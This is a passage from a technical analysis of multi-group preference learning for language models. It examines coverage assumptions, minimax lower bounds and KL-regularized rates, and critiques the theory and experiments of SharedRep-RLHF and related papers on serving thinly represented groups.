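The widths have to be combined only because one policy serves everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. Each of $T$ sampled users makes one comparison. For each group separately, their method, GLHF, bounds the average margin by which any permitted fixed mixture of responses could beat the learned policy in that group's comparisons. The leading term of group $k$'s bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{Tp_k}$, where $p_k$ is the group's share of users. With 100,000 users, the bound would be based on about 1,000 comparisons for a group with a 1% share and about 50,000 for a group with a 50% share. The small group's limited data would weaken only its own bound, apart from a logarithmic term in the number of groups.

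Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. They measured distortion, which is a group's welfare under the best fixed mixture divided by its welfare under the learned policy. The highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for a method that serves everyone the same mixture. Serving groups different mixtures is not possible in Zhong and colleagues' setting, because the groups have to share a policy.

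### Every group at its worst at once

Giving every group its lowest plausible value at once adds no extra pessimism under the egalitarian rule, because only one group's low value affects the result. Under the utilitarian rule it is conservative. If the groups' errors are independent, the learner is unlikely to have overestimated every group's value by the full width of its confidence interval.

A joint confidence set takes this into account. Let $e_m$ be the error in group $m$'s value, and allow only combinations of errors with $\sum_m (e_m/u_m)^2\le 1$. For two groups this is an ellipse inside the rectangle that the separate intervals form. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average can then be too high by at most

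$$\frac1M\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^M u_m^2}.$$

For B this is $\frac12\sqrt{0.047^2+0.5^2}$, about 0.251, compared with 0.274 for the rectangle. The gain is small because one group accounts for nearly all of the sum. With ten groups of width 0.5 each, the limit would be 0.158 instead of 0.5.

This calculation, which Zhong and colleagues do not make, overstates the joint set's advantage. The ellipse is smaller than the rectangle, so it contains the true values less often unless the learner enlarges it. If the errors are normally distributed and both sets must contain all the true values with 95% probability, the two-group rectangle extends 2.24 standard errors in each direction and the ellipse 2.45. Enlarging the ellipse to match raises its figure for B from 0.251 to 0.275, which cancels the gain. For ten equally covered groups, the multiples are 2.80 and 4.28, and the joint set's allowance is still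 less than half of the rectangle's. Joint sets therefore help when many groups have similar widths, but hardly at all when the problem is one thinly covered group.

Research on combinatorial bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks a set of options and observes each one's result, contains a similar limit. For independent options, *Batch-Size Independent Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (2022) derives an interval for the combined reward that is proportional to

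$$\sqrt{\sum_i\frac1{T_i}+\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{T_{\min}}},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of records for option $i$ and $T_{\min}$ is the smallest of these numbers. With the example's counts of 450 and 4 and a failure probability of $\delta=0.05$, the sum is 0.25 and the second term is 7.4. So the smallest count can dominate even an interval designed to exploit independence.

Independence may also fail. *Batch-Size Independent Regret Bounds for the Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2019) obtains a root of summed squares without assuming independence, using only the smoothness of the reward function. For an average, though, this gives only the root mean square of the widths, which for B is 0.355, worse than the plain average. The separate intervals don't require independence. Latham and Moharrami have both groups label the same pairs of responses, and they can allow any dependence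 between the two labels on a pair because they combine the groups' confidence sets by adding their failure probabilities.

The method of Zhong and colleagues estimates the groups jointly, through an unknown space of dimension $r$ that is assumed to contain all the groups' weights (a later section examines this assumption). An error in estimating that space affects every group, so the final errors are not independent. Their appendix nevertheless contains a bound on the sum of the groups' squared errors, which they use only as a step toward separate bounds. Taking that sum as the confidence set for the utilitarian rule, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz across groups, gives a corollary that they do not state. The suboptimality is at most a constant times

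$$\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M C_m^2\Big)^{1/2}\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r+\frac{rd\log d+\log(1/\delta)}{M}\Big)}.$$

Compared with the bound that Zhong and colleagues publish, the root mean square of the coefficients replaces their maximum, and a leading term of $r$ under the square root replaces one of $r^2$. The improvement from $r^2$ to $r$ holds even when all groups have equal coverage.

### What the sampling assumption excludes

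The choice between an average and a maximum matters only if the coefficients differ, and the theorem's assumptions almost rule that out. Zhong and colleagues assume that every group's prompts and response pairs come from one distribution. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ of the feature differences under that distribution has eigenvalues that are all above some positive constant. They also assume that each group's number of comparisons $n$ is large relative to $d+\log(M/\delta)$. Their first lemma then shows that, with high probability, for every group,

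$$0.9\,\Sigma_*\preceq\Sigma_m\preceq 1.1\,\Sigma_*,$$

which means that $u^\top\Sigma_m u$ is within 10% of $u^\top\Sigma_* u$ in every direction $u$.

Since $C_m^2=\bar\phi^\top\Sigma_m^{-1}\bar\phi$, the assumption implies that the largest coefficient is at most $\sqrt{1.1/0.9}$, or about 1.11, times the smallest, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. Zhong and colleagues name a potentially larger $C^*$ as one of the difficulties of learning from several groups, but under their assumption it can be at most 5.4% larger than the coefficient of the common distribution. Using the maximum instead of the average therefore makes the bound only slightly looser, and no group is noticeably worse covered than another.

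The running example violates the assumption. In the direction of B, the covariance entry is 0.5 for the majority and 0.04 for the minority, and no single value is within 10% of both. If both groups had drawn their pairs from a distribution split evenly between A and B, the minority would have had about a 3 in $10^{24}$ chance of comparing B four times or fewer in 100 draws. Coverage becomes this uneven when groups compare different responses, for example because they write their own prompts or because a developer collects their comparisons separately.

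The sample-size condition can also fail for a small group that samples its pairs exactly as the others do. Suppose the features are 4,096 outputs of a language model and a group supplies 500 comparisons. The group's covariance matrix has rank at most 500, so it is zero in at least 3,596 independent directions and cannot be within 10% of a matrix that is positive in those directions.

The assumption also weakens the case for pessimism, which requires the data to cover only the target policy. If every eigenvalue of $\Sigma_*$ is bounded away from zero, the data cover every policy, so this looser requirement improves only the constants in the bound.

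The paper's supporting evidence does not involve uneven coverage either. In the 24-group simulation, every group spreads its comparisons as evenly as possible over the same pairs. The proof of the lower bound, which limits how well any learner can do, gives every group an identical copy of one dataset. The groups' coefficients are therefore equal, so the proof cannot show whether a maximum over groups is unavoidable.

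Estimating each group separately removes the need for a common distribution. Zhu and colleagues' confidence set for a single group is valid regardless of how the other groups' comparisons are distributed, and a union bound makes all $M$ sets valid together with high probability. If $\Gamma_m$ is the radius of group $m$'s set, the width for that group is at most $2\Gamma_m C_m$. The loss is then at most the average of $2\Gamma_m C_m$ under the utilitarian rule and at most the largest value of $2\Gamma_m C_m$ minus slack under the egalitarian rule. These bounds are not in the published theorem, but they allow uneven coverage. However, $\Gamma_m$ grows with the full number of features $d$. Zhong and colleagues weaken this dependence on $d$ by using the shared space, and their proof repeatedly uses the common covariance to convert errors on the observed pairs into errors in that space.

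### Unequal sample sizes

The theorem assumes that every group has the same number of comparisons, $n$. Zhong and colleagues remark that their results remain valid for unequal numbers if $n$ is replaced by the smallest $n_m$. The replacement is safe because a group with more comparisons has a smaller error than the bound assumes, but it ignores the larger groups' extra comparisons. In the running example, it would set $n=100$ for both groups, raising the majority's illustrative width for B from 0.047 to 0.141 and the average from 0.274 to 0.321, although the data are unchanged.

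The remark can also combine the largest coefficient from one group with the smallest sample from another. Suppose one group has 10,000 comparisons and a coefficient of 10, and another has 100 comparisons and a coefficient of 1. Each has an illustrative width of $C_m/\sqrt{n_m}=0.1$, but the corresponding product in the theorem is $10/\sqrt{100}=1$, ten times the width for either group. With separate estimation, the learner can keep each group's coefficient with its own sample size, and the maximum becomes $\max_m C_m/\sqrt{n_m}$, up to the factors in $\Gamma_m$ that all groups share.

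## Can any method avoid the need for data from each group?

The upper bounds in the previous section apply to pessimistic learners, and a cleverer method might lose less. A minimax lower bound sets a limit on every method at once. For a class of problems $\mathcal{Q}$, it bounds

$$\inf_{\hat\pi}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathrm{SubOpt}_Q(\hat\pi)$$

from below. Each method meets the problem in the class that is worst for it, and the bound is a loss that even the best method cannot avoid there. Other problems in the class may be much easier. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, point out that their own method can need less data than their lower bound on some problems. This is no contradiction, because the bound only says that some hard problems exist.

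### One problem copied M times

Zhong and colleagues prove such a bound for several groups. Consider all problems where the largest coverage coefficient is at most $\mathcal{C}$. If $r>6$, $\mathcal{C}\ge 2$ and $n$ is at least of order $r\,\mathcal{C}^2$, every learner loses at least a constant times

$$\mathcal{C}\sqrt{r/n}$$

on one of them. The proof takes the hard single-group problem of Zhu and colleagues, in which a rarely compared response is slightly better or slightly worse than a well-tested one, and gives the same rewards to all $M$ groups. It then draws a single dataset of $n$ comparisons, including the answers, and hands a copy to every group. Any policy now has the same value for each group, so the Nash welfare equals that value and the problem is the single-group one again. The average and the minimum of equal numbers are also that number, so the argument covers all three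 welfare rules.

The copying of answers matters because, if identical groups had answered independently, a learner that guessed they were alike could have pooled $Mn$ comparisons, and its loss on these problems could have been smaller by a factor of $\sqrt M$, about 4.9 for 24 groups. Zhong and colleagues use shared data only in this proof and assume independent datasets elsewhere.

The hard problems also violate two assumptions of the upper bound. The diversity assumption requires the groups' weight vectors to span the whole shared space of dimension $r$, with no direction much weaker than the others. Formally, the $r$-th singular value of $\Theta^{*\top}\Theta^*/M$ must be positive, where the columns of $\Theta^*$ are the groups' weights. Identical groups give $\Theta^*$ identical columns, so it has rank one and every singular value after the first is zero. The comparisons also give no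 data on a third of the $r$ dimensions, so the proof needs a pseudoinverse, whereas the upper bound assumes that the covariance is positive in every direction.

The lower bound is still correct, because its class of problems is defined without these assumptions. But the two theorems bound the loss on different problems. Zhong and colleagues note that their upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of about $\sqrt r$. Even without that gap, the theorems would not show that the upper bound is tight where it applies.

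The theorem establishes that coverage matters, but it only considers the case where all groups are poorly covered. It therefore leaves open whether poor coverage of one group does harm when the others are well covered.

### Two responses and one thin group

A smaller construction, which is not in the paper, settles that. It has one prompt and two responses, X and Y. The majority values both at 1. The minority values one at $0.5+D/2$ and the other at $0.5-D/2$, and the learner is not told which is which. It may be told everything else, including $D$ and the majority's exact rewards. It receives $k$ minority comparisons of X with Y and any number of majority comparisons.

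The majority is indifferent in both cases, so its answers are coin flips and carry no information about the minority. Each minority answer favors the better response with probability $1/(1+e^{-D})$. The KL divergence between the two cases is $D\tanh(D/2)$ per answer, which is at most $D^2/2$, so for $k$ answers it is at most $kD^2/2$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on how differently any learner can behave in the two cases. The probability that it picks X can differ between them by at most

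$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{kD^2}{2}}=\tfrac12\sqrt k\,D .$$

The learner's probabilities of choosing wrongly in the two cases therefore add up to at least $1-\frac12\sqrt k\,D$, and the larger one is at least half of that. Under the egalitarian rule a wrong choice costs $D$, because the minority is worst off whichever response the learner picks. The learner's average loss in the worse case is then at least

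$$\frac D2\Big(1-\frac{\sqrt k\,D}{2}\Big).$$

A larger $D$ makes a mistake worse but easier to avoid. The bound is largest at $D=1/\sqrt k$, where it equals $D/4$. If the objective is the equal-weight average of the two groups, a wrong choice loses $D/2$ and the bound is $D/8$. Mixing the two responses does not help, since the minority's value changes in proportion to the mixture.

| Minority comparisons $k$ | $D$ | Egalitarian: bound | Egalitarian: best possible | Average: bound | Average: best possible |
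|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.015 |

The "best possible" columns give the exact worst-case loss of the best learner for these two cases. That learner follows the majority of the $k$ answers and flips a coin on a tie. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound that is only about a fifth below the exact loss.

These losses depend only on $k$, so neither adding a million majority comparisons nor replacing pessimism with another method would change any number in the table. The bound is a quarter of the illustrative width $1/\sqrt k$ used earlier, or a quarter of $C_m/\sqrt{n_m}$ for the minority alone. So under the egalitarian rule, no method can remove the dependence on one thinly covered group when that group is the worst off. With $M$ equally weighted groups, the corresponding bound for the average is $D/(4M)$. At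 $k=4$ and $M=100$ that is 0.00125, so averaging does dilute the effect of one thinly covered group.

The construction can also meet the diversity requirement that identical groups fail. Suppose two groups replace the indifferent majority, one valuing X at 2.5 and Y at 1.5, and the other the reverse. Their preferences cancel in the average, and neither is ever worst off. The three groups' weights now span a two-dimensional space with a condition number of about 4, but the minority's answers are still the only evidence of what it prefers. Knowing the shared space exactly would not help, because the minority's position in it would still be unknown (the next section covers when other groups' data does help).

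### When the minority's data is not needed

The argument applies only if the minority could plausibly have either of two sets of preferences for which different responses are best. If one policy is best for every set of preferences that the analyst considers possible, the learner can choose it without data from the minority.

Under the utilitarian rule, data from the minority is unnecessary when, after weighting, the majority's preference outweighs the strongest preference the minority could have. In the running example, the majority prefers A to B by 0.2. With equal weights, A is best unless the minority prefers B by more than 0.2. With weights of 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, the threshold is 1.8. Whether the minority's preference could exceed either threshold depends on the assumed limit on rewards. If the only assumption is that the minority's weight vector has length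 at most 2, the minority could prefer B by up to 2.8, which exceeds both thresholds. The minority's group weight would have to be below about 0.066 for its preference to be unable to change the outcome.

If the majority preference falls short of this, the problem is still at least as hard in the worst case, but the hard cases are now minorities that nearly balance the majority. With equal weights, these minorities prefer B by $0.2+D$ or $0.2-D$. They are at least as hard to tell apart as the minorities above, and the bound is again $D/8$.

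Under the egalitarian rule, a group's preferences are irrelevant if it is far enough above the minimum. Suppose the majority values X at 0.4 and Y at 0.6, and the minority gets at least 1 from either. Y is then the right choice whatever the minority prefers. But the learner can't tell from the model alone that the minority's values are this high, because the linear model's limit on the weights allows every group the same range of values around the common constant $C_0$. Without outside knowledge, it still needs some data from the minority. It needs much less, though, because it only has to establish that the minority's value exceeds 0.6, not which response the minority prefers.

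### Does a penalty for leaving the reference policy help?

For a single source of preferences, penalizing KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$ can make the loss shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) obtained this rate assuming that the reference policy covers responses broadly. Zhao and colleagues showed that the reference policy only needs to cover the target policy.

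Their proof shows where the speed comes from. Let $g^*$ be the true reward, $\hat g$ the pessimistic estimate, and $J$ the average reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[(\hat g-g^*)^2\big].$$

The loss depends on the square of the reward error because the penalized objective is smoothly curved around its best policy, so a small departure from that policy lowers the objective roughly in proportion to the square of the departure. An error of order $1/\sqrt n$ therefore gives a loss of order $1/n$. The proof uses pessimism to limit which policies the data must cover. Without it, the average on the right would be over some policy between the learned one and the target, and the data would have to cover that policy too.

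Coverage is still needed. Zhao and colleagues prove that for small errors the required sample size grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, here the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference policy. Later results for one source of preferences also depend on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a coverage-dependent lower bound for every purely offline method that learns from pairs sampled from a base policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves the $1/n$ rate with the two arguments of the KL divergence swapped, but it also assumes that the data cover the target policy.

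Zhao and colleagues find penalties that remove the coverage coefficient, such as the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare responses more heavily. They explain that these penalties keep both the target and the learned policy close to the reference. The data need not cover unusual responses because the target hardly uses them.

The two-response example shows what this means for a thin group. Let the reference policy choose X and Y equally often, and set $\eta=2$. With $k=100$ and $D=0.1$, the egalitarian target under the penalty gives the minority its preferred response only 55% of the time. A learner that ignores the data and keeps choosing at random loses

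$$\frac1\eta\log\cosh\frac{\eta D}{2}\approx 0.0025$$

on the penalized objective. The two-case argument shows that no learner can guarantee less than half of this, so the bound does fall like $1/k$. Measured by the minority's actual welfare, however, the random policy loses 0.05 and the penalized target itself loses 0.045. Both exceed the 0.031 that the best learner loses in the worse of the two cases without a penalty. Most of the improvement in the rate comes from a less demanding target.

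The fast rate also holds when the answers are randomized to protect people's privacy. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) flip each answer at random with a known probability before the learner sees it. They prove upper and lower bounds that both shrink like $1/n$, but with a smaller effective sample. At a privacy parameter of 1, 100 comparisons are equivalent to about 21 without noise, so a group with little data would effectively have even less. They also trained a small language model on 38,821 comparisons. At a privacy parameter of 0.1, these were equivalent to roughly 97 by the same formula, and the model won 53.0% of its test contests, compared with 53.8% for the model before preference training.

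### Several groups under a KL penalty

The closest multi-group analyses from 2025 and 2026 do not establish a $1/n$ rate. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) allows a wide family of welfare rules, including the minimum, with a KL penalty. It reduces the nonlinear problem to a series of linear ones and proves sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per round goes to zero, which is weaker than a $1/n$ rate. Latham and Moharrami study two groups that both label every pair of responses, so neither group can be worse covered than the other. Their error radius for each group's rewards is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $N$ labeled pairs, and their allowance for the protected group's minimum is proportional to that radius, not to its square.

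The extension looks straightforward for the utilitarian rule. The average of the groups' rewards is a single reward function, so the squared-error inequality applies to it, and the error from a group with little data is multiplied by $1/M$ before squaring.

The egalitarian rule is different when the target policy balances two groups. Suppose the majority values X at 1 and Y at 0, while the minority values X at 0 and Y at $b$, with $b$ close to 1. A policy that chooses X with probability $p$ gives the majority $p$ and the minority $(1-p)b$. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p=b/(1+b)$. The objective has a sharp corner at this optimum, and a KL penalty centered on $p=1/2$ does not smooth it because the penalty is nearly flat there. An error in $b$ moves $p$ by about a quarter as much, and one group loses about that amount, so the loss grows linearly rather than quadratically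 with the error.

With $b=1\pm1/\sqrt k$ and $\eta=2$, the two-case argument gives a loss of at least 0.011 for 100 minority comparisons and 0.0012 for 10,000, even on the penalized objective. The bound shrinks at the ordinary $1/\sqrt k$ rate, about tenfold for a hundred times more data. A general $1/n$ guarantee for egalitarian welfare would therefore have to exclude targets where two groups tie for the minimum, and policies that compromise between groups will often be such targets.

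## Can other groups' data make up for thin data from a small group?

Other groups' data can help a small group only if something ties their preferences to its own. In the previous section's two-response construction nothing did, so a million majority comparisons told the learner nothing about the minority. Most analyses assume that a shared representation supplies the tie. Zhong and colleagues write every group's weights as

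$$\theta_m = U\alpha_m,$$

where the matrix $U$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The columns span a space of dimension $r$ that all groups share, and the $r$ numbers in $\alpha_m$ give group $m$'s position in it. Every group's answers depend on $U$, so all the data help to locate the space. Only group $m$'s answers depend on $\alpha_m$, so its position has to come from its own comparisons.

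Fitting each group separately takes $Md$ parameters, while the shared model takes $dr+Mr$. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same count for a method that learns one reward model per person. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, $M = 24$ groups and a shared space of dimension $r = 8$, the totals are 98,304 and 32,960. The reduction is much larger for a single small group, because once the other groups' data have located the space, its own comparisons have to determine only 8 numbers instead of 4,096. With 500 comparisons, the ratio of parameters to data, on which the squared error depends, falls from 8.2 to 0.016.

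The total falls only if there are more groups than shared dimensions. Any two weight vectors lie in some two-dimensional space, so assuming that two groups share a space of dimension 2 adds no restriction.

### Coverage inside the shared space

If the learner knows $U$, the group's coverage coefficient becomes

$$\big\|(U^\top\Sigma_m U)^{-1/2}\,U^\top\bar\phi\big\|_2 ,$$

which is never larger than $C_m$, because the model now allows fewer errors. It can still be infinite, if the group never compared responses that differ along some shared direction that matters to the target policy.

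If the analyst in the running example assumes $r=1$ and takes every group's weights to be a multiple of the majority's, (0.9, 0.7), groups differ only in the strength of their preferences. The minority's coefficient for B falls from 5 to 0.78, and its illustrative width falls from 0.5 to 0.078. The 96 comparisons of A provided no information about B when the learner fitted the minority separately, but they now do because the two rewards have a fixed ratio.

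But the minority values A at 0.35 and B at 0.7, and (0.35, 0.7) is not a multiple of (0.9, 0.7). A least-squares fit to the minority's 100 comparisons gives a multiple of about 0.40, which puts the reward at 0.36 for A and 0.28 for B. The interval for B runs from 0.20 to 0.36, far below the true value of 0.7. The pessimistic learner again picks A under the egalitarian rule. With 10,000 more minority comparisons of A, the estimate for B would settle at 0.27, with an interval less than 0.01 wide. The wrong shared space thus replaces the wide interval from separate fitting, which contained the true value, with a narrow one that excludes it. Pessimism guards against uncertainty within the assumed model, so it does not protect against an error in the model itself.

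### What the guarantees ask of the small group

Park and colleagues analyze a newcomer who was not among the original labelers. Their method learns the representation from $p$ people with $n$ comparisons each, freezes it, and fits the newcomer's $r$ parameters to the newcomer's own comparisons. Leaving out constants that depend on the preference model, the squared loss is at most the squared coverage coefficient times

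$$\frac{r\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{p\,n}+\frac{r+\log(1/\delta)}{n_0},$$

where $n_0$ is the newcomer's number of comparisons (the paper sets it equal to $n$) and $\log\mathcal N$ measures the size of the model class, of order $r(d+p)$ for a linear representation. Everybody's data shrink the first term and only the newcomer's data shrink the second. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound for personalization that is proportional to $\sqrt{r/n}$. The number of people does not appear in it, so recruiting more of them cannot push a person's error below that level.

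The first term also takes many comparisons to reduce. With 4,096 features and $r=8$, its main part is $dr^2$, about 262,000, divided by the total number of comparisons.

A pessimistic learner needs an allowance for both sources of error. If $\hat U$ and $\hat\alpha_m$ are the estimates, the error in the target policy's value splits exactly into

$$(\hat\alpha_m-\alpha_m)\cdot\hat U^\top\bar\phi\;+\;\alpha_m\cdot(\hat U-U)^\top\bar\phi .$$

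More comparisons from the small group reduce the first part of the error. The second part comes from error in the shared space, and it can be large if the target policy's responses have features that few groups compared. The same issue arises in offline reinforcement learning over several tasks, where Bose, Du and Fazel (2024) extended the analysis of shared representations. The algorithm then needs a penalty for uncertainty in the representation as well as one for uncertainty in the small group's position. The added penalty doesn't require more data from the small group, but the other groups' data must cover the responses that the small group's best policy would use.

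The published theorems do not cover the groups with the least data. For example, the sample-size condition of Zhong and colleagues excludes a group with 500 comparisons and 4,096 features. Park and colleagues make a similar assumption about each person's covariance matrix under every candidate representation, and they estimate that linear representations require about $d$ samples. This requirement looks too strict for a new group, though. Once the representation is frozen, only the learned space and the true space matter. Together they have at most $2r$ dimensions, so a number of comparisons proportional to $r$ should be enough if those comparisons vary along every shared direction. Neither paper states this refinement.

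The diversity assumption, that no direction of the shared space is much weaker than the others, is harder to relax. Suppose 23 groups have the same weight vector and the 24th has one of equal length at right angles to it. The shared space has dimension 2, but the two singular values in Zhong and colleagues' condition are 23/24 and 1/24, a ratio of 23. With $M$ groups the ratio is $M-1$, but the theorem requires it to stay below a constant. The other 23 groups' answers do not depend on the 24th group's direction, so finding that direction among 4,096 features again means estimating thousands of unknowns from one group's data.

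So sharing data helps a small group when its preferences are a different mix of those found across the larger groups, but it does little for a group with a kind of preference the others lack.

### A bound without the group's own sample size

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, then trains the policy to maximize the lowest group's reward, with a KL penalty for deviating from the reference policy. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reran a MaxMin-RLHF experiment on movie reviews with fewer and fewer minority comparisons. The minority had to supply about 20% of the comparisons before its score came near the majority's.

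Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the max-min objective but puts a shared linear layer between the language model's features and the groups' reward outputs. Each group's weights are a weighted average of $r$ common columns, which stand for traits such as a liking for brevity. The central lemma bounds every group's error by

$$\|\hat\theta_m-\theta_m\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}+\lambda B_{\max}^2}.$$

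Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all $N$ comparisons pooled across groups, $B_{\max}$ limits the length of the columns, and $\lambda$ is a small number that the analyst can set to $1/N$. The right-hand side then goes to zero as $N$ grows, however few comparisons group $m$ supplied.

Setting the group's sample to zero shows that this cannot be right. Suppose the majority in the running example has any number of comparisons, split evenly between A and B, and the minority has none. The data then have the same distribution whether the minority's weights are (0.35, 0.7) or (0.35, −0.7). These two vectors are 0.99 apart in the norm of the lemma, so any estimate is at least 0.49 away from one of them. For at least one of the two possible minorities, the error is therefore at least 0.49 with probability at least 1/2, no matter how large $N$ is. The lemma assumes only the linear reward model,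 which the example satisfies.

The mistake is in the appendix, where the proof reaches a sum of $v_i\,x_i\cdot\Delta_m$ over all groups and their comparisons. Here $\Delta_m$ is group $m$'s error, $x_i$ is the feature difference in comparison $i$, and $v_i$ is the noise in its answer. Mukherjee and colleagues take a single $\Delta_m$ out of the whole sum and multiply it by the noise from everyone's comparisons, which is valid only if every group has the same error. They make the same replacement in the squared terms on the other side of the inequality.

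Without that step, the argument can still bound the groups' errors in total. Up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sum_{m=1}^M\frac{n_m}{N}\,\|\Delta_m\|_{\Sigma_m}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{r(d+M)}{\gamma^2N}.$$

This inequality allows one small group to carry the entire error. For a single group it gives only $r(d+M)/(\gamma^2n_m)$, which is worse than the $d/(\gamma^2n_m)$ from fitting each group separately. Getting down to $r$ parameters per group also requires proving that the estimated space is close to the true one, as Zhong and colleagues and Park and colleagues do. That proof again requires the diversity assumption and the group's own data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026, AAAI proceedings version) has the same lemma.

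### A gap that should close

From the lemma Mukherjee and colleagues derive a comparison of the two methods. Whenever the methods choose different policies for a group, the theorem claims that MaxMin-RLHF loses more by at least

$$\rho_{\min}\,\xi_m-(\text{a term that vanishes as }N\text{ grows}).$$

The factor $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt, and $\xi_m$ is a gap between rewards, assumed to be positive. Fitting each group separately would thus have a permanent disadvantage.

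If the minority's share stays at 1%, however, its own sample grows with the dataset, from 100 comparisons in 10,000 to a million in 100 million. Where the data cover the best response, the loss of a pessimistic learner fit separately to the minority's $n_m$ comparisons shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_m}$. No other method can beat this learner by more than its loss, so any advantage from using other groups' data must also shrink toward zero.

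The gap is also zero under the paper's own definition. Mukherjee and colleagues define $\xi_m$ as a minimum over every reward model in their class, which includes the model that gives every response a reward of zero. Under that model, all responses have the same reward, so $\xi_m=0$ and the assumption that it is positive fails.

Removing the zero model from the class would not fix the theorem. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the group prefers one response by 1 on the first prompt but by only 0.01 on the second. After enough comparisons, both methods will get the first prompt right but may still disagree on the second, where a mistake lowers the expected reward by $0.5\times0.01=0.005$. If the class contained only models close to the true one, $\xi_m$ would be about 1 and the theorem would imply a difference of about 0.5. This happens because the proof treats two different policies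 as if they differed on the prompt with the large gap.

The bound on the number of comparisons that SharedRep-RLHF needs has the same problem, because it relies on the lemma and depends only on the total $N$. It also relies on the claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy under the KL penalty is the most random. A small example contradicts this claim. Suppose one group values A and B at 1 each, another values them at 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy chooses both equally often. The second group is worse off under every policy, but the first group's ideal policy is more random because that group is indifferent between A and B.

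### Experiments with simulated minorities

The experiments do not depend on these proofs. In the first, a GPT-2 model already trained on IMDb movie reviews continued a review from its first few words. The simulated majority wanted short continuations, and the minority's score put 70% of its weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. The second used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy model. Both groups gave correctness 20% of the weight. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority to Socratic, step-by-step explanation. GPT-2 models of two sizes served as reward models. In both experiments a program labeled the pairs by comparing the groups' scores, so the labels had none of the noise of the Bradley–Terry model.

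The table gives the minority's average score under each method and the share of prompts on which that score beat its score under a policy trained with the true rewards. That policy scored 0.808 on IMDb and 0.415 on GSM8K.

| Task | Minority share | Score, MaxMin | Score, SharedRep | Win rate, MaxMin | Win rate, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| IMDb | 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 25.2% | 26.0% |
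| IMDb | 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| IMDb | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 24.0% | 31.5% |
| GSM8K | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| GSM8K | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| GSM8K | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| GSM8K | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| GSM8K | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

On IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF at every tested share of data from the small group. At a 1% share, it closed about 44% of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and the policy with true rewards. On GSM8K, it did clearly better than MaxMin-RLHF at shares up to 10% but worse at 15% and 20%.

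On GSM8K, SharedRep-RLHF's minority score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share rose from 1% to 20%, although more minority data should improve estimation. MaxMin-RLHF also did much worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% one. The reported errors are between 0.002 and 0.004, far smaller than these changes, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

A third, preliminary experiment used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue data. The majority was the worse-off group. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as a gain for the minority without harm to the majority, whose win rate rose from 41% to 43%. But both methods aim to maximize the worse-off group's score,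 and by that max-min objective the average result got worse.

None of the three experiments tests the low-dimensional assumption. Each has two groups, and the shared layer has a width of 2 on IMDb and the dialogue data and 16 on GSM8K. When the layer has at least as many columns as there are groups, each group can have its own column, so the shared model can represent any pair of reward functions that separate models can. Shared and separate models would therefore give the same rewards if fitted to the same frozen features by exact maximum likelihood. Among the widths compared on IMDb, the largest gain in the minority's score came at 32, which is too wide to restrict two groups.

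The improvement must therefore come from how the networks train. Gradient steps on the majority's comparisons change a layer that the minority's output also uses, so after a few passes over the data the minority's reward may shift toward the majority's preferences. That would help when the groups share a preference, such as brevity on IMDb, and hurt once the minority has enough data of its own. This explanation fits the reversal on GSM8K, but nobody has tested it. A proper test of a shared space would need many more groups than dimensions, including one small group.

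### Merging and splitting groups

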